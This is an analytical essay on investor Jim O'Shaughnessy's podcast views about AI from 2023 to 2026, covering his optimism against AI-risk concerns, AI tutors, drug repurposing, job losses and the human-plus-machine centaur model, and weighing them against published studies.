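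He also gave McCormick a historical explanation. He had asked his company's AI lab to find out how people had reacted to "every innovation", and he said the pattern of resistance went back to Socrates, who objected to writing. Portrait painters hated photography. Symphony orchestras bought newspaper advertisements against records, and Hollywood lobbied Congress against home video before making a lot of money from it. In his view, people who were good at the old skill lose out to the new one and then look for reasons to condemn it, so they judge a book or a film by how someone made it instead of by whether it is any good.

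That describes some of the hostility to AI in the arts quite well. As evidence about AI's dangers, though, it has the same flaw he criticised in early stock-market studies, which left out companies that had gone bankrupt. It includes writing, photography, records and home video, which all turned out well, but omits warnings that proved right, such as those by public-health scientists in the 1920s against putting lead in petrol. Some people who fear AI also have no old skill to protect, such as Emad Mostaque, who ran an AI company.

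O'Shaughnessy has faced this kind of argument himself. When he predicted the internet crash in 1999, at 39, commenters called him an old fogey who didn't know what he was talking about. The kinds of shares he specialised in were doing terribly at the time, so his critics could plausibly have dismissed his motives as those of a displaced incumbent, and they would still have lost their money. He told McCormick that the uniform opposition had made him feel he was right.

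McCormick, who is also an optimist, said he had thought of cryptocurrency's open, decentralised networks as something beautiful, and that his optimism had led him to underestimate that "if people see the opportunity to do bad things, they will". O'Shaughnessy's case for open AI risks the same mistake. Just after O'Shaughnessy called pessimism easy and lazy, McCormick said that plenty of people were still pessimistic about AI, "and rightly so", and mentioned how hard the job market can be for the young.

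His better argument is about forecasts rather than the people who make them. In the 2025 episode he told Arbesman that Thomas Malthus, who predicted in 1798 that population growth would lead to famine, was right about population growth. Malthus wrongly assumed that the food supply could not keep up. He did not foresee the Haber-Bosch process, which makes fertiliser from nitrogen in the air and helps to feed eight billion people. On this view, pessimists can list the problems ahead but not the solutions that nobody has discovered yet.

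That is a good reason to distrust a confident prediction of doom, but the undiscovered things can also be bad. In the same conversation, O'Shaughnessy said that unknown unknowns are the ones that "come and bite you". He discussed the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of how population and industry might exhaust the planet. He said the model had done well on population and industrial output but had missed the big shocks, such as the oil embargo and the break-up of the Soviet Union.

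In 2026 O'Shaughnessy discussed the bet between the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich, who expected shortages, had bet that the prices of five metals would rise during the 1980s, and he lost. O'Shaughnessy complained that Ehrlich had been wrong all his life yet was more famous than Simon. Arbesman replied that the bet might have been a toss-up with different start and end dates, and that the real mistake may be certainty in either direction. O'Shaughnessy said he couldn't agree more.

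He calls himself a "rational optimist", meaning that he expects people to make a lot of mistakes and then fix them. This works for mistakes people can recover from, but he knows from finance that some mistakes can't be fixed. In 2025 he talked about traders, who can make money for ten years and then lose everything on one wrong trade, and he agreed with the idea that they are closer to reality because their errors have real consequences. People who fear an AI catastrophe think humanity could make a mistake like that. To answer them, he would have to argue that such a mistake is very unlikely or that something would limit the loss.

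### The guests

Infinite Loops has had many guests who talk about AI, including several between May and July 2023, according to podm8's episode list. Jason Crawford writes about the history of technological progress and argues that its dangers are real problems for people to solve. Chen Qiufan, a Chinese science-fiction writer, co-wrote *AI 2041*, a collection of ten stories about life with AI, some of them dark. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, studies how people can work with AI. Brian Roemmele, an enthusiast for AI that people run on their own computers, gave O'Shaughnessy the term HumanOS. Richard Craib runs a hedge fund that trades on predictions submitted by outside data scientists.

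The more recent guests in CastFox's list, from November 2025 to April 2026, are similarly mixed. Jean-Marc Daecius, O'Shaughnessy's chief of staff, explained why he may be the last human to hold the job. Alex Petkas discussed Plato's fear that writing would make people forgetful. Tomás Pueyo's topics included why the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines, might have been right. Some of these guests have serious doubts about technology, but neither list includes anyone known mainly for arguing that AI will probably escape human control. The two lists cover only part of a run of more than 300 episodes, so such a guest may have appeared at another time.

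At least one guest, Mostaque, came to think catastrophe was as likely as not, but his episode came out before he gave those odds or called for a pause. O'Shaughnessy didn't give Nadig his own odds or say whether he would support a pause. His optimism doesn't settle either question, since someone can expect AI to do far more good than harm and still want to slow down its most dangerous forms.

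## What he expects AI to do for medicine, education and work, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 O'Shaughnessy told Nadig that the uses of AI that excited him most were medical research and tutors that adapt to each child. He still talks about both, but he has since spent more time on what AI will do to jobs, and he has become more worried about it.

### Tutors

O'Shaughnessy said that children learn in different ways and that an AI tutor can keep changing a lesson until it suits the child. Nadig added that one-on-one tutoring works well but that nobody can provide it for everyone. As evidence, O'Shaughnessy said Stability AI had a remit to educate a third of Malawi's schoolchildren. He said in the conversation Neuwirth published that the children with AI tutors were "way ahead" of those in traditional classrooms. He stressed that the results were early and that nobody had done a formal study.

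Nobody seems to have published one since. Malawi's government runs a large tablet programme with the charity Imagine Worldwide, and randomised trials there have found gains in reading and arithmetic. But the children work through prepared lessons at their own pace, without a chatbot, so the trials support individual practice on a tablet, which is only part of what O'Shaughnessy was promising.

Later experiments with chatbots give him some support. The World Bank study *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) tested an after-school programme in Nigeria in which pupils used a chatbot with guidance from teachers. After six weeks they did clearly better than pupils who had not been offered a place. But the comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching time.

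*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did much better on practice problems, but when they later took an exam without it, they scored 17% worse than students who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this drop.

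O'Shaughnessy often complains that schools install a "correct answer machine" in children's heads, as he put it to the business writer Sangeet Paul Choudary in *AI and our System Reshuffle*, a September 2025 episode of Infinite Loops. An ordinary chatbot can do the same harm, so the design of an AI tutor matters as much as access to it. O'Shaughnessy has a financial interest in AI education because his firm has invested in several companies in the field.

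### Old drugs and failed hypotheses

His favourite medical example in 2023 was protein folding. He told Nadig that humans had tried for 60 years and "never got anywhere", and that AI then did it in about six months. He was right to be impressed by AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, but its developers worked on it for years and relied heavily on earlier human work, training it on more than 100,000 structures that scientists had already worked out in laboratories.

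In May 2024 he talked to Ritholtz about drug repurposing, the use of an existing medicine against a different disease. Viagra, for example, began as a treatment for angina. That month he also interviewed Grant Mitchell, who runs Every Cure, a non-profit that uses AI to look for new uses for existing medicines. Infinite Loops (2024) lists "biomedical knowledge graphs" and "neglected latent knowledge" among the interview's topics.

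A knowledge graph is a network in which points represent drugs, genes, proteins and diseases, and lines represent known connections between them, such as a drug blocking a protein. A program learns which patterns of connections tend to link a disease to a drug that treats it, then scores other pairs of drugs and diseases, including pairs no specialist has considered. Researchers examine the most promising pairs and decide which to test.

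David Fajgenbaum, co-founder of Every Cure, nearly died five times from Castleman disease, a rare immune disorder, before finding an old drug that worked for him (Marrs-Riggs and Roche, *Every Cure*, 2025). By February 2024 he had been in remission for ten years, Mitchell said in Schulz's *Spotlight On* (2024). Fajgenbaum found the drug by studying his own blood samples, long before today's AI. His recovery is good evidence for repurposing old drugs, but it doesn't show how much AI adds. In October 2025 he said his organisation had "proven it works" and was already helping patients, though his statement is weaker evidence than trial results would be.

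O'Shaughnessy went too far when he told Ritholtz that drug developers could test on a computer model of a person and "don't have to test it on humans or animals". Computers can narrow the list of candidates, but regulators still want to see what a drug does in patients. He knows how often promising treatments fail in patients, and he opened another episode by asking his guest Saloni Dattani, a writer on global health, why every innovation in healthcare was for mice. Dattani discussed how to make it easier for people to volunteer for trials and how to test five drugs in one trial instead of one drug against a placebo. Many old drugs have also lost their patents, so no company stands to earn much by paying for a trial.

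AI has also helped find new drugs. In 2025 *Nature Medicine* published a trial of rentosertib, a drug that Insilico Medicine developed with AI to treat a lung-scarring disease. Patients on the highest dose gained some lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost some. The results justified a larger trial, but with only 71 patients they could not establish that the drug works.

O'Shaughnessy's most original medical idea is to have a language model produce one hypothesis after another that it predicts will fail, and to put them in a database open to all scientists. He told Ritholtz that scientists rarely look for things that don't work, because they win grants and publish papers by finding things that do. In September 2025 he told Choudary that his company would carry out the plan once its AI lab was running.

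He has identified a real problem, but his remedy doesn't involve running experiments. He likes to compare negative results to the dog that didn't bark in Sherlock Holmes. Holmes could draw a conclusion because the dog was there and stayed quiet. A scientist learns much less from a model's guess that a drug won't work, because nobody has tested the drug, and a program could produce millions of such guesses. A database of real failed experiments would be more useful, and AI could help build it by finding them in old reports and laboratory notebooks.

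### Plumbers, actuaries and prompt engineers

When Nadig asked in 2023 who would gain and who would lose, O'Shaughnessy said plumbers, massage therapists and physical therapists could expect a great decade, because machines could not easily do physical work. Junior bankers, junior associates and beginning actuaries would lose their routine tasks, but he thought this might be good for them. An actuary who no longer spent 40% of the day copying and pasting could invent new ways of measuring risk.

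That depends on the employer, because a firm whose software takes over 40% of the work of five trainees can keep all five in more interesting jobs or keep only three. O'Shaughnessy described only the first possibility to Nadig. By September 2025 he was telling Choudary that junior jobs were disappearing, along with the chance to learn from experienced colleagues. He said AI never complains about endless corrections, which banks had paid trainees well to put up with.

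In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found support for this darker version in American payroll records. They reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations had not seen this decline. The timing does not prove that AI was the cause, since technology companies were also cutting back after the pandemic, but the pattern remained when the researchers excluded those companies.

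*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found almost no change in pay or hours among Danish workers. People who used chatbots saved about 3% of their working time on average, far below the 40% O'Shaughnessy imagined for actuaries. Both studies cover the period before AI agents became good at long tasks, so they are a poor guide to the size of later effects.

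O'Shaughnessy also expected AI to create jobs that nobody could yet imagine. His example in 2024 was the prompt engineer, who specialises in writing instructions for AI. The job soon lost its appeal as models became better at understanding ordinary requests. Metacast's *Ethan Mollick — How AI Changes Everything* (2023) lists "Prompt crafting is not the future" among the topics of an episode O'Shaughnessy had recorded a year before he gave that example.

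The phone assistant he had expected within months was also slow to come. In May 2024 he was still telling Ritholtz what it would do, such as find a restaurant where the two had once had lunch. That June, Apple promised a Siri with this kind of access to personal information, then postponed it in March 2025. Agents made faster progress in offices. In Sana's *A case for friction, mentorship, and experimentation in the AI era*, Mollick describes systems that can carry out tasks lasting several hours.

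### The artist and the wand

O'Shaughnessy answers fears about work by arguing that people and machines will do best together. "The approach that's gonna win is human plus machine," he told Ritholtz in May 2024. Others call this the centaur model, after the half-human, half-horse creature. He expected AI alone to produce a flood of films and writing, most of it bad, and thought the "magic" would come from adding a person.

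His example was Wand, a drawing tool made by a start-up he had invested in. An artist gives the program some of their own work and asks for variations, which it produces quickly and cheaply. The artist picks a promising one, redraws it and sends it back, repeating the process until satisfied. One user told him, "I would never have thought to do it this way," but loved the result.

O'Shaughnessy told Ritholtz that his publishing company, Infinite Books, could use AI to translate an author's book into French or Spanish. It could also copy the author's voice from a short recording to make an audiobook, even in a language the author does not speak. If a book sold unusually well in Omaha, an AI agent could find local podcasts and offer them an interview. He said these tools already worked and that other publishers were leaving them "on the floor".

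These services would save authors time and might get books translated that would otherwise stay in English. But an author who can't read French can't judge the French edition the way an artist judges a drawing. To keep a human in the loop, the publisher would need a translator to check it, which is one of the jobs the process is supposed to make unnecessary.

Infinite Books tests several covers on potential readers, whose preferences can overrule the staff's taste. In *The Last Human Chief Of Staff*, an episode from February 2026, O'Shaughnessy described a case in which the whole team hated the winning cover. He sided with the readers, because "market is right". This is sensible publishing and consistent with his years as a quant, but it leaves less room for the expert human judgment that Wand depends on.

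### Above and below the algorithm

When O'Shaughnessy interviewed Mollick in June 2023, one topic was "Is the centaur model the future?" Three months later, Mollick and his colleagues published *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which partly answered that question through an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks suited to GPT-4, consultants who used it finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better results. On a problem chosen to make GPT-4 err, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Many of the consultants did not know when to distrust the AI, which people need to know to work well with it.

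Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, thinks this kind of judgement will become the main skill at work. In the 2024 episode *How I Learned To Stop Worrying and Love The Allocation Economy*, he compared using AI with managing people. New managers and people who use models both have to learn when to delegate and when to check every step. Few people have managed a team, but Shipper expects many to manage models and to earn their living by deciding how to allocate work.

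O'Shaughnessy agreed enthusiastically and said that people with good taste would do very well. But he added a qualification he had not given Ritholtz, that he believed in the centaur model "for now". He thought work made by AI alone lacked a human spark, but he expected that work to improve. When he proposed an AI "writers' room", in which simulations of admired authors would help a living writer, several writers told him the idea was an abomination.

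Choudary and O'Shaughnessy both reject the popular saying that AI won't take your job but a human using AI will. Choudary's reason, however, also casts doubt on human plus machine. He argues that a tool can make workers better at their jobs and still make them easier to replace. London taxi drivers once spent years memorising the city's streets. With a navigation app, a newcomer can follow the same route, and a company such as Uber can treat the two drivers as interchangeable. Choudary describes such drivers as working "below the algorithm", while the people who design the system work above it.

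The consultants' experiment shows how this could happen in office work. With AI, consultants with below-average scores improved by 43%, and those with above-average scores by 17%. This helps the weaker consultants but narrows the advantage that the stronger ones can charge for.

O'Shaughnessy accepted the argument and recalled a London cabbie who had angrily told him that his hard-won knowledge was now worth little. He said he feared a "cognitive chasm" between people who thrive with AI and people who can't. The two men disagreed about the remedy. Choudary would slow some automation to give workers time to move, for instance by keeping people in a job until machines reached 90% accuracy instead of 70%. He thinks a universal basic income would leave the broken system in place. O'Shaughnessy wanted to keep it as an option, though he considered the evidence against it "fairly overwhelming".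 That evidence is more mixed than he suggests. Some trials have found that people work a little less, while others have found clear benefits, especially in poor countries.

In 2026 Choudary returned for *How AI Will Reshape the Knowledge Economy*. He asked who would have any judgement in twenty years if companies stopped hiring beginners, since workers acquire judgement by doing the work. This challenges the popular claim that AI will do the work and humans will keep the judgement. Choudary admitted that he had no very good advice for the young. O'Shaughnessy thought they would probably excel because they were growing up with AI, and pointed to the brilliant teenagers who apply for his fellowships, though these applicants are far from typical. He also admitted that he had not foreseen how many young people would be hostile to AI.

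O'Shaughnessy applies his principles at his own company. Jean-Marc Daecius got his job there by promising to be O'Shaughnessy's "last human chief of staff". He wants AI to read his email, rank his tasks and tell him when he has time for serious work. When he was once asked to write a proposal, he spent the weekend building a working program with AI instead, and the firm now uses the program almost every day. In their February 2026 conversation, O'Shaughnessy said that AI should do anything it can do, which would free talented people for better work and also meant that his firm did not need a hundred employees.

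He wasn't worried about talented people, but about a 55-year-old who had done the same job for 30 years and lost it through no fault of their own. He said society had to do something for such people and that he was willing to try everything. But his rule that AI should do whatever it can means the human share of the work shrinks each time AI improves, so talented people aren't safe forever either.

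### How long the human part lasts

The centaur model earned its reputation in chess. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult computers. In 2005 two amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters, because they were better at deciding which program to trust. Programs have since improved so much that a person who overrules the best ones will usually choose a worse move. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days to think, almost every game ends in a draw.

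*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found a similar pattern in other kinds of work. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The pair tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. O'Shaughnessy knew this from investing, where he refused to let anyone overrule his models.

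Teams in these experiments did noticeably better at creating things than at making decisions, which is encouraging for Wand. However, few of the experiments involved creative work, and all used AI from before mid-2023. As AI improves, it will outperform people at more tasks, and human help has tended to make results worse on tasks where AI outperforms people.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, shows more clearly how quickly that is happening. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, building plans and video games. An AI agent receives the same instructions and files and does the whole project by itself. Human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. At first, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported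 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at high effort.

If the trend continues, it will count against O'Shaughnessy's 2024 view that most work by AI alone would be poor. But the index compares AI and people working separately, so it can't show whether a freelancer using the same model would beat both. It also leaves out projects that require discussion with the client. In the projects it includes, people have already decided what to make and written the instructions, and people judge the results.

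In art and publishing, someone still has to decide whether a book needs writing or whether a drawing is the one they wanted, and a more capable machine can't simply settle that for them. Chess players never had to make such choices, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Human-machine teams therefore have a better chance of lasting in art and publishing than in chess. That doesn't guarantee many jobs, since a client can make these choices without hiring a freelancer.

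O'Shaughnessy has become more cautious about how long the arrangement will last. In the 2026 conversation with Choudary, he said that AI might one day become creative and that he lacked the expertise to judge, but that for now it was a tool in the hands of a curious person.
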